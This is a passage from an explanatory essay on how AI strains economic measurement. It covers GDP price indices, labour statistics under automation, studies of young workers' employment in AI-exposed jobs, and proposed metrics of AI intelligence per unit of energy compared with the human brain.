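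**Households.** Suppose a family pays a lawyer $10,000 one year and gets the same work from an AI model for $10 the next. If BEA recorded this as a 99.9% fall in the price of legal work, real GDP would include as much legal work as before. If BEA instead recorded the family as buying no legal work and $10 of software, real GDP would be $9,990 too low. The error is the same if the family spends the saved $9,990 on a holiday. Nominal GDP then stays level, and real GDP should rise by $9,990 but doesn't.

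The price indices for legal services suggest that BEA would make this mistake. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over about 30 years and could now fall to 50 cents. Yet the consumer price index for legal services rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and 2024. Its components may have moved differently from the price of a will, but the index cannot capture people replacing a lawyer with a chatbot.

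New work that AI does inside firms is weaker evidence that GDP is missing output. Statisticians have never counted an employee's memo or literature review as separate output. If a firm buys 100 AI reviews at $2 each and sells nothing more as a result, the AI company's value added rises by $200 and the firm's falls by $200. If the reviews help the firm make better or cheaper products, the benefit should appear in its sales, its costs or the quality of what it sells, though that quality is hard to measure. By contrast, much of the new work AI does for households is unpaid production or consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out by design.

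SemiAnalysis puts the labour cost of tasks that current AI could replace or substantially help with at about $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. It describes this as exposed labour, not missing output, and says most of its evidence so far points to AI helping workers. SemiAnalysis tracks these tasks for paying subscribers, which gives it a reason to stress the gap. It gives no estimate to support its claim that dark output could become most of the economy.

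### What statistical agencies have done

BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) set out plans to change some of the price indices that matter here in its September revision, though not because of AI. For legal services, BEA would replace the consumer price index, which had become erratic, with producer prices for the kinds of legal work that households buy. This should give a steadier figure, but producer prices measure what law firms charge, so they would still miss households that turned to AI instead. BEA also planned to add prices for game publishing and hosting to the deflator for consumer software.

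Another of these changes could make AI's effects harder to see. BEA used to deflate spending on portfolio management and investment advice with a price index, but it planned to estimate the quantity of these services from the industry's employment data instead. If AI let the same number of advisers serve twice as many clients, this estimate would show little or no growth.

BEA has made more progress on measuring the production of AI. Its researchers Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) summarised how to measure it with standard accounting methods. One option is a satellite account, which gathers activity from many industries into a single set of tables without changing headline GDP. In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora, promised experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy within the year, covering data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use (Arora 2026).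 BEA now reports that it has released them. It calls them statistics on the "American SI economy", because President Trump signed an order in September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

BEA's research covers more than its published accounts. Its 2026 *Research Spotlights* include a working paper on counting free AI services in GDP and productivity, and papers on treating data that firms produce for themselves as an asset, which would raise average growth between 2002 and 2024. Other BEA work links heavier use of AI to higher productivity and lower prices. However, the results in *Early Estimates* became less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread, so they are weak evidence that AI caused the gains.

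Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a survey that includes questions about AI. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that reported using it rose from about 13% in September 2025 to 40.7% by October 2026, but part of that increase came from a change in wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows the two series with a gap between them because they aren't comparable.

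Outside groups want more frequent and more detailed data. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked BLS, BEA and the Census Bureau to study AI's effect on the labour market, and that two bills in Congress would create a research hub to coordinate the work. The group recommends asking about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year and in the fortnightly survey more often.

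Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an interagency task force, common standards for measuring AI use, and an index of how intensively each sector and region uses generative AI. The index would combine surveys with usage data from AI companies. That data could show how many tokens law firms and households buy, which no survey records well. To correct real GDP, statisticians would also have to judge whether a will that AI drafts for 50 cents is as good as one from a lawyer. If it is, they would have to treat the two as the same service when measuring prices.

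## What labour statistics mean when machines do most of the work

Even if statisticians measured AI's output and prices perfectly, labour figures would mean something different in an economy where people did little of the work. Suppose that in an economy of 100 workers, machines take over most jobs. Output doubles, human hours fall by 90% and hourly pay doubles, all in constant prices. The remaining work could go to a few people or to everyone:

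| Per week | Before | After, if 10 people keep full-time jobs | After, if everyone works 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Total hours | 4,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Output | $400,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Output per hour | $100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Hourly pay | $60 | $120 | $120 |
| Average pay per worker | $2,400 | $4,800 | $480 |
| Labour share | 60% | 6% | 6% |

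Output per hour rises 20-fold, which is correct but a poor measure of how well people or machines perform. Those who still work may be doing what they did before, while the machines add to output without adding to hours. GDP also includes output that only replaces worn-out machines. If replacing them cost $60,000 a week before and $500,000 afterwards, the amount left for everything else would fall from $340,000 to $300,000, even though output per hour rose 20-fold. Output per hour would also be a poor guide to pay, since wages would have had to reach $1,200 an hour to keep up with it.

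Hourly pay, output per hour and the labour share are the same in both "after" columns, although life in the two economies would be very different. Employment figures differ, and so does average pay per worker, but average pay doubles in the economy where 90 people have no job, because it leaves them out. The unemployment rate could mislead even more. It mostly counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it would be 90% if all 90 kept looking and zero if they all gave up. The share of all adults with a job would be the same in both cases.

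The labour share becomes more informative. A move from 60% to 59% could come from how statisticians treat the self-employed, but a fall to 6% means that most people's living standards depend on what they own or what the government gives them. In Restrepo's model, the share tends to zero as compute grows. The labour share does not show who owns the machines, however. If all 100 people owned equal shares of them, each would receive $7,520 a week from the machines, about three times the old wage, but if one person owned them all, the 90 without jobs would have no income of their own.

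### Why average pay can rise when nobody gets a pay rise

Average pay depends on who has a job as well as on what each job pays. Suppose a firm employs 50 juniors at $30 an hour and 50 seniors at $60, an average of $45. As juniors leave, the firm replaces only some of them, until it has 20. The average rises 14%, to about $51, although nobody's pay has changed. Economists call this a composition effect. It was large in April 2020, when millions of low-paid Americans lost their jobs and average hourly earnings jumped by nearly 5% in a month.

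Productivity can rise for the same reason. If the firm's juniors produce $50 an hour and its seniors $100, output per hour also rises by 14%, but total output falls by 20%. Someone who saw only the two averages might think the firm was thriving.

SemiAnalysis finds that in the parts of the US economy most exposed to AI, employment is falling and wages are rising relative to other sectors. It treats this combination as distinctive evidence of AI displacement, but a firm that cut junior hiring because of high interest rates would produce the same pattern. Two existing statistics largely remove the effect of workforce composition on average pay. The Employment Cost Index from BLS tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs, and the Atlanta Federal Reserve compares the pay of the same people a year apart. Neither includes people who were never hired.

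### Evidence on jobs and pay

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. They estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–2019 growth path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million and the expected number at 33.4 million. The researchers say the gap comes from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs, and that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of it.

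The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If trend growth had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower since 2019, there would be no gap. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, a change that doesn't depend on any assumed trend.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed study of young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much a language model could help with their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment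 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay did not adjust. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help them with tasks. The researchers judged how people use AI from records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

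Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment growth among young workers was 18 percentage points lower in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. They call their results descriptive, and there are good reasons not to attribute the whole gap to AI. It falls to 9 points after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, after also allowing for interest rates and remote work. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, which makes it hard to separate AI from anything else that has reduced demand for graduates. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

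A general hiring slowdown could also hit this age group hardest, an argument that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) includes in its survey of the research. People spend at most four years in the 22-to-25 bracket, so if firms stop hiring, employment in the bracket falls quickly as workers turn 26. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that hiring of young people into exposed jobs fell by more than a general slowdown would explain, and that jobs that don't require a degree show a similar gap.

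Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare the recent decline in young workers' employment in exposed industries with the declines after earlier recessions. Using government data on employment by industry, they measure each decline relative to older workers in those industries and to both age groups elsewhere. By the end of 2025 the relative decline was about 16%. It was about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09, long before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment seems to have held up. A household survey gave a relative decline of about 12%, which shrank to 2% when the data were added up differently.

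A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in the unemployment rate. In the government's monthly household survey up to August 2026, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

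These two findings are compatible. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed, so the damage appears in earnings, not unemployment. The household survey also reaches few recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment would be hard to detect.

The strongest evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use to government records of pay and hours. They found no effect on either, with estimates precise enough to rule out changes of more than 2%. Unlike the American studies, theirs had data on who used chatbots. But they surveyed 25,000 workers in only 11 exposed occupations, and their records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work unaided. Timing also limits Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which found that the mix of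 occupations in the US had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

The evidence on pay is less consistent than the evidence on employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations where people use AI heavily and no detectable effect on employment, the reverse of the pattern in ADP's records. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was none among top earners. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, so some of the later slowdown may not be due to AI.

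Most of these studies find, in some form, that fewer young people are starting careers in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the cause. No study shows a general loss of work.

### Counting machines as workers

Pal calls AI agents and robots "the new demographics", and Bob Sternfels, who runs the consultancy McKinsey, has included AI agents when describing the size of its workforce. Counting such machines in official statistics would require a unit of machine labour, and the obvious candidates work badly.

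Statisticians could count the human hours that machines replace as labour. In the economy of 100 workers, producing $800,000 of output at the old rate of $100 an hour would take 8,000 hours. People work 400 of them, so statisticians would count the other 7,600 as machine labour. Measured productivity would then stay at $100 an hour however much the machines improved, because every improvement would count as extra labour.

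Counting AI agents is a poor way to measure machine labour, because the same software can run as one copy or a thousand. Counting the hours that machines run would give a simple chatbot the same weight as a robot surgeon. Human hours are a rough unit too, but people differ much less from one another than machines do. SemiAnalysis points out that AI has no equivalent of horsepower, which let people compare engines with animals, although even then nobody added steam engines to the number of horses.

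Growth accounting treats robots, chips and software as capital because firms invest in them and replace them when they wear out, and their owners receive the income they earn. A firm that rents AI by the token is buying a service, and the capital belongs to the data centre's owner. Counting machines as labour would not change total factor productivity (TFP), because the formula weights the growth of each input by the income it earns, and relabelling machines changes neither their growth nor their income.

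TFP is also a better guide than output per hour to how well the machines work. Suppose the stock of machines in the 100-worker economy grew fourfold. For changes this large, statisticians use logarithms and average the old and new income shares, which gives weights of 0.67 for capital and 0.33 for labour:

*ln 2 = 0.67 × ln 4 + 0.33 × ln 0.1 + TFP growth*

*0.69 = 0.93 − 0.76 + 0.52*

The last term means TFP rose by about 69%. If the economy had needed eight times as many machines to produce the same output, TFP would have risen by only about 6%. Output per hour would have risen 20-fold in both cases.

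Relabelling machines as workers would do the most harm to the labour share. If all income from machines counted as pay for work, the share would rise from 6% to 100% and would no longer separate workers' income from owners' income. A better solution is to publish the quantity of machine work next to the human figures. Restrepo's worker-equivalents and Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP both keep human and machine work separate.

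### Taxes, benefits and interest rates

American employers and employees together pay 15.3% of most wages towards Social Security and Medicare, and payroll taxes supply about a third of federal revenue. At that rate, payroll taxes in the 100-worker economy would raise $36,720 a week before automation, or 9.2% of output, and $7,344 afterwards, or 0.9% of output.

Spending on pensions could rise as contributions fell. Social Security sets new retirees' pensions partly from an index of average earnings, which covers only people who work. If ten of every hundred workers kept full-time jobs at double the pay and the rest stopped working, the index would double, raising new pensions while contributions fell by 80%. A composition effect, in which average earnings rise because lower-paid workers lose their jobs, would also raise new pensions, but by less.

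Governments could tax profits, spending or machines instead. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot at a level similar to the worker it replaces. That would bring back the problem of deciding how many workers a machine is worth, and companies would have a financial reason to argue for a low number.

US unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job and had earned enough beforehand, so graduates who cannot find work usually do not qualify. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring less, as ADP's records suggest, claims will stay low. Investors and the Federal Reserve, who watch weekly claims for early signs of a recession, would then get little warning of the fall in hiring.

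Employment would still matter as a goal. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants governments to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The employment rate would then show how well the policy was working instead of how much human labour businesses needed.

Central banks watch wages because labour is the largest cost of production. They divide hourly pay by output per hour to get unit labour cost. In the 100-worker economy, this falls from 60 cents per dollar of output to 6 cents, so a 10% pay rise would add 0.6% to the cost of production instead of 6%. Wage growth would then be of little use in predicting inflation, which would depend much more on profit margins and the prices of electricity, chips and land.

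Composition effects could mislead a central bank much sooner than that. Rising average pay is normally a sign that employers are short of workers, and so a reason to raise interest rates. But if it rises because juniors can't find work, higher rates would make their position worse. According to SemiAnalysis, Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump later chose to chair the Federal Reserve, argued in December 2025 that policymakers who waited for the data would be late to see that the economy could grow faster without inflation. He said policymakers would have to "make a bet". The bet is risky if he is wrong about the timing, because low rates would encourage still more spending on data centres, which raises demand before it adds much to supply.

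### When labour statistics would stop being useful

Labour statistics are still informative in late 2026. US hours are rising slightly, and pay makes up more than half of nonfarm business output. The labour share is at a record low, but that doesn't mean the statistic has failed.

Output per hour would probably lose its meaning first, and the clearest sign would be that output no longer depended on human hours. Today, a strike or a public holiday reduces production. If half the remaining workers in the 100-worker economy stayed at home for a week and output did not change, output per hour would double to $4,000, although nothing about production had improved. Statisticians could look for this in individual industries, beginning with heavily automated ones such as data centres. Another sign would be a long period in which output per hour rose rapidly while TFP barely changed.

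Average wages would stop describing ordinary people's finances once most adults lived mainly on income other than wages. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job. If that share fell below half while output kept growing, the average wage would cover only a minority of them, and household income from all sources would be a much better guide.

The labour share would remain useful for longest, but statisticians could not measure it precisely near zero. The two official estimates of US GDP already differ by more than 1%, so a fall in the share from 3% to 2% could be measurement error. How statisticians treated the self-employed would matter even more. If a woman owned a workshop of robots and supervised it for an hour a day, statisticians would have to decide how much of her income was pay rather than profit. In an economy full of people like her, that decision would largely determine the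 labour share.

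## How intelligence per unit of energy is defined and measured

If output came to depend on machines instead of working hours, energy would be an obvious thing to compare it with, because every machine uses energy and engineers can meter it. Pal's first law compares intelligence with energy but gives no unit for intelligence. Researchers who have tried to measure such a ratio have counted correct answers, dollars, hours of work saved, benchmark scores or tokens.

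A watt measures how fast something uses energy, and a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules (3.6 megajoules, MJ).

### Correct answers per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, wanted to know whether AI models that run on a desktop computer or laptop could take over work from data centres. They used two main ratios:

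*intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power*

*intelligence per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per answer*

Energy is power multiplied by time, so intelligence per joule depends on how long an answer takes, but intelligence per watt does not. If two computers each draw 100 watts and answer 70% of questions correctly, both score 0.007 per watt. But if one takes 10 seconds per answer and the other takes 100, the slower one uses ten times as much energy per answer. Intelligence per joule is therefore the closer match to Pal's law, although the paper is named after the per-watt version.

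The test set had about a million questions. Half were real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran more than 20 models on eight main types of chip. A model scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For chat requests, which have no single correct answer, it scored 1 if an AI judge rated its reply at least as good as a much larger model's. They then paired a leading small model of each year with a chip of the time:

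| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Power implied by the ratio | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |
| Intelligence per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |

Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years because accuracy tripled and power use fell by about two-fifths. Intelligence per joule rose 18-fold because newer chips also produce answers faster.

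Accuracy is an awkward measure of intelligence. It cannot exceed 100%, so better models could raise the 2025 score by at most 40%. A poor system can also get a high score if it uses very little power. One that drew 10 watts and answered only 10% of questions correctly would score 0.01 per watt, more than twice the best result in the table.

The score also depends on the mix of questions. The best single model handled 88.9% of the chat requests but 64.9% of the reasoning problems, so at the same power it would score 37% higher on chat alone than on reasoning alone. Small models still fail about 95% of the hardest reasoning problems, but those failures barely lower an average over a million mostly easier questions.

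Results also depend on how many questions the hardware handles at once. With one question at a time, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as Apple's M4 Max. When the B200 handles 64 questions at once, its accuracy per joule rises another 11- to 20-fold. Data centres can group questions from many users this way, but a desktop computer with one user rarely can, so testing one question at a time makes data centres look much less efficient than they are.

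### Dollars and hours per megajoule

Accuracy gives a trivia answer the same weight as an engineering design. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, instead weight each piece of work by what it would cost to have a person do it. They use 220 tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work that OpenAI published in 2025, with five tasks for each of 44 occupations. Their two ratios are:

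*net value per joule = (value of successful work − cost of running the AI) ÷ energy used*

*time saved per joule = (expert's hours − AI's hours, on successful work) ÷ energy used*

A task that takes an expert four hours, in an occupation with a median wage of $50 an hour, is worth $200. The AI gets the full $200 if an AI judge rates its work at least as good as the expert's, and nothing if not. Its failed attempts still add to the cost and the energy. Zeinali and colleagues ran five models on their own hardware so that they could measure the energy directly:

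| Model | Net value per task | Energy per task | Net value per MJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $72 | 0.430 MJ | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $64 | 0.516 MJ | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41 | 0.097 MJ | $418 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $38 | 0.137 MJ | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35 | 0.103 MJ | $336 |

Gemma 4 31B produces 2.5 times as much value per megajoule as GLM 5.2, but only 56% as much per task. At 10 cents per kWh, GLM's electricity costs about 1.2 cents per task and Gemma's about 0.3 cents, so GLM produces an extra $32 of value per task for less than one extra cent of electricity. Gemma would be the better choice only for someone with a fixed supply of power and more tasks than that supply could cover.

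Models that cost about the same to run can use very different amounts of energy. GPT-OSS 120B and GLM 5.2 both cost about $2 and take about 22 minutes per task, but GPT-OSS 120B uses 68% less energy. The running cost is mostly the rent of the hardware for those 22 minutes, which doesn't depend on how heavily the chips are used.

GLM's net value per megajoule varies widely by type of work. Engineering tasks yield about 10% more net value than software tasks, but software yields 27% more per megajoule ($524 against $414). Office and administrative work yields only $40 per megajoule. In concierge and recreation work, GLM matches the expert 96% of the time but yields only $134 per megajoule because the work is poorly paid.

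Wages therefore affect the ratio as much as the AI's abilities do. When Zeinali and colleagues replace median wages with mean wages, GLM's net value rises from $168 to $195 per megajoule, although the AI does the same work. The choice of expert matters even more. GLM's net value per megajoule falls by 70% and its time saving by 65% when it is compared with experts who used AI themselves, because those experts work faster and their work is harder to match. As more professionals use AI, the measured return from replacing them should fall.

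Extra attempts and extra chips can also lower the return on energy. Giving GLM four attempts at each task raises the value of its successful work from $74 to $93 per task but cuts net value per megajoule from $168 to $49. Running Qwen3.6-27B on eight Nvidia H100 chips instead of one finishes tasks 22% sooner but uses 3.2 times the energy to produce almost the same value.

The comparisons between occupations are the weakest part of the evidence because each occupation has only five tasks. When Zeinali and colleagues removed one task at random from each group of occupations, the group with the greatest time saving per joule still ranked first in only 40% of trials. The AI judge also agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 decisions. Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the value from wages rather than measuring GDP.

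### Scores per unit of training compute

Both of these papers measure the energy of using a finished model. InfiX AI's researchers propose a ratio for training in *InfiX-V1* (2026), which they call intelligence per compute. It covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They assume that each extra point on a benchmark takes more compute as the score approaches 100%, which leads to this formula:

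*intelligence per compute = (1 − score)^(−1/α) ÷ training compute*

Here 1 − score is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and α controls how quickly progress gets harder. Halving the errors takes 16 times as much compute if α is 0.25 and four times as much if α is 0.5.

The choice of α can reverse a ranking. Take a model that scores 80% after one unit of compute and another that scores 90% after ten units:

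| | Model with 80%, 1 unit | Model with 90%, 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence per compute, α = 0.25 | 625 | 1,000 |
| Intelligence per compute, α = 0.5 | 25 | 10 |

The InfiX researchers estimate α from the open models they compare with their own, so the result depends partly on which competitors they include. They average scores on 23 benchmarks, chosen from 44 candidates after dropping many that were noisy, rarely used or nearly identical to others. Their base model scores 80.6, almost level with the 80.9 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has more than seven times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The InfiX base model's intelligence per compute is about eight times that of the next-best model.

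They attribute this to training a small model first and enlarging it in stages. In their experiments, adding layers partway through training reached the same error with about 20% less compute than training at full size from the start. But a company measured the eightfold lead on its own model with its own formula, which leaves out later training stages and failed experiments. Compute also differs from energy use, since an old chip can use several times as many joules as a new one for the same calculation.

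### Joules per token

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate the energy needed to produce one token. Their middle estimate for current models is 1.8 joules, so one kWh can produce about two million tokens, or 1.5 million words. The measurements they draw on range from about 0.4 to 7 joules per token, depending mainly on model size.

They compare this with a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

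*minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2*

In this formula, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin, about 300 at room temperature. At that temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Litowitz and colleagues count 12 bits per token, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. Today's models use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times that much.

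The gap may overstate the room for improvement, because the minimum counts only the information in the finished token. Producing that token takes around a trillion arithmetic operations, each of which erases many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the minimum would rise to about three millionths of a joule, and today's hardware would use about 600,000 times as much. Better algorithms could reduce the number of operations, so neither figure is a firm prediction of how far efficiency can rise.

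Tokens are easy to count, but they are a poor unit of intelligence because a wrong answer can contain as many as a right one. Models' answers have also been getting longer, so energy per answer can rise even as energy per token falls.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which means it doubles roughly every two and a half years. Computers improved faster between 1946 and 2009, when computing per unit of energy doubled every year and a half.

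Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an 18-fold gain in intelligence per joule over 16 months, and attribute 3.1-fold of it to better models and 5.9-fold to better chips. The chip gain is far larger than the usual trend would produce in that time, but the age of the chip that represents 2023 may explain most of the difference. Nvidia's data sheet for that chip dates from March 2019, and the M4 Max came out in 2024. If the per-joule comparison used these two chips, a 5.9-fold gain over five and a half years is about 1.4-fold a year, close to the usual trend.

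Models can improve faster than chips because engineers can change a model without building a factory. One common way to save energy is to store a model's numbers with 4 bits instead of 16. Saad-Falcon and colleagues find that this cuts energy use by a factor of about three and lowers accuracy by a few points. Engineers also save energy by training small models to do what only large ones could do before.

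Falling prices overstate these gains. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between late 2021 and late 2024. Better chips, lower numerical precision, better software and smaller models all cut energy use, but part of the price drop came from competition between suppliers, which lowers profit margins without saving electricity.

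### No agreed unit, and no agreed boundary

Thinking has no standard unit of measurement. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses another definition, which treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and combines it with Landauer's limit. The paper's measure divides power by intelligence, so a lower number is better. It can't be converted into accuracy, dollars or tokens, so a gain in one is a poor guide to the size of the gain in another. Pal's definition of intelligence is broader than all of these.

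Energy has an agreed unit, but researchers still have to decide which energy to count. Four choices matter most.

A large training run can use tens of gigawatt-hours. If one used 50 gigawatt-hours (180 million MJ) and the model then did a billion tasks, training would add 0.18 MJ to each. If it did only 100 million tasks, training would add 1.8 MJ, four times what GLM 5.2 uses to do a task. The same model would therefore appear more efficient the more it was used. For the industry as a whole, Litowitz and colleagues put training at 30 to 40% of AI's electricity use in 2024.

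**Cooling and other overheads.** Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure only the AI chip's energy use. Zeinali and colleagues also include the ordinary processor and the memory, but not cooling or the rest of the building. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* includes these overheads, and had to double the energy per operation found in earlier research to match official electricity statistics. Estimates of AI's energy use can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, apart from any error in measuring intelligence.

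Chips draw power even when they are idle, waiting for data, other chips or customers. Litowitz and colleagues report that clusters used for training typically achieve only 45 to 55% of their theoretical speed, and that failures and restarts add about 30% to training time. An energy estimate based only on a chip's advertised efficiency and the size of the job would leave out most of this waste.

A server that handles 20 requests at once has one electricity meter, so researchers have to divide the measured energy among the requests. Zeinali and colleagues split the energy at each moment among the requests still running. When they instead gave each request an equal share of the total, with no change in what the AI did, software work replaced engineering as the group with the greatest time saving per joule.

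If cooling and idle time added 20% to GLM 5.2's energy use and training made up 35% of the total, each task would use about 0.79 MJ instead of 0.43 MJ, and its net value would fall from $168 to about $91 per megajoule. These percentages are illustrative, but the adjustment is larger than many of the differences between models.

### The comparison with the brain

In the essay on randommacro394532, Pal writes that "biological humans cannot compete with software at pure intelligence efficiency". The human brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.16 kWh over an eight-hour working day, which would cost 1.6 cents at 10 cents per kWh. Comparisons with machines go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, who estimated in the 1950s that a vacuum tube used about 100,000 times as much energy per operation as a neuron.

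Results from Zeinali and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the energy efficiency of AI and the human brain on real work. GLM 5.2 saved 3.8 hours of expert time per megajoule, and Gemma 4 31B saved about 10.7. An expert's brain uses 0.27 MJ in 3.8 hours and 0.77 MJ in 10.7 hours, so on these tasks it is more than three times as efficient as GLM but only about 30% more efficient than Gemma. The comparison slightly understates AI's efficiency because the hours saved are net of the AI's running time.

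A brain cannot work without a body, though, and most office workers also need a computer. The answer changes completely as the worker's side of the calculation expands:

| Energy counted for the worker | Per hour worked | Worker's energy ÷ GLM's | Worker's energy ÷ Gemma's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, during work (20 W) | 0.07 MJ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Brain and laptop, during work (50 W) | 0.18 MJ | 0.7 | 1.9 |
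| Whole body, during work (100 W) | 0.36 MJ | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Whole body, all day and night | 1.1 MJ | 4.1 | 12 |
| Average person's share of world energy use, all day and night (2,500 W) | 27 MJ | 100 | 290 |

A value above 1 means the AI uses less energy than the worker, as in the last three rows. Pal is therefore right if we count all the energy a worker uses, but wrong about these models if we count only the brain's.

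The middle rows are less certain than they look because the table leaves out the energy used for AI training and cooling. Doubling GLM's energy to allow for them would halve every figure in its column, and a worker's whole body would then use less energy than GLM during working hours. The comparison also depends on the type of work. In legal tasks GLM saved 1.5 hours per megajoule, and a lawyer's whole body uses about 0.5 MJ in that time. In software tasks it saved 7.3 hours per megajoule, and a developer's body uses 2.6 MJ in that time. When the AI fails at a task, it uses energy without saving any time.

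The bottom row favours AI the most, but it is the least useful for deciding who should do a job because most of the energy in it heats homes, moves people around and makes the things they buy. People would still use that energy if a machine took over their work, and their bodies would still use 100 watts. An employer who replaces a worker with AI saves the energy used by a laptop, an office and a commute, and adds the energy used by a data centre.

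Pal's case should grow stronger with time, however. If chips keep improving 1.3-fold a year, that alone would bring a model like Gemma level with the brain on these tasks in about a year, and one like GLM in about five. Better models would shorten both times. Zeinali and colleagues tested only models that they could run themselves, so the strongest closed models may do better or worse.

How far machines could surpass the brain is much less certain. The essay *Brain Efficiency* considers the possibility that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the practical limits of physics allow. In that case, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, but at 1.3-fold a year, a millionfold improvement would take more than 50 years. The essay also distinguishes energy efficiency from learning efficiency, which is how much experience a system needs to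 reach a given level of skill. People become competent at most jobs after seeing a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on, and ratios based on energy use don't measure this advantage.

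## Whether intelligence per unit of energy could be the core economic metric

A rough ratio of intelligence to energy is good enough for an engineer choosing between chips, but Pal would judge a whole economy by it, which is a much more demanding use. The best argument for doing so starts from an old example about deer and beavers.

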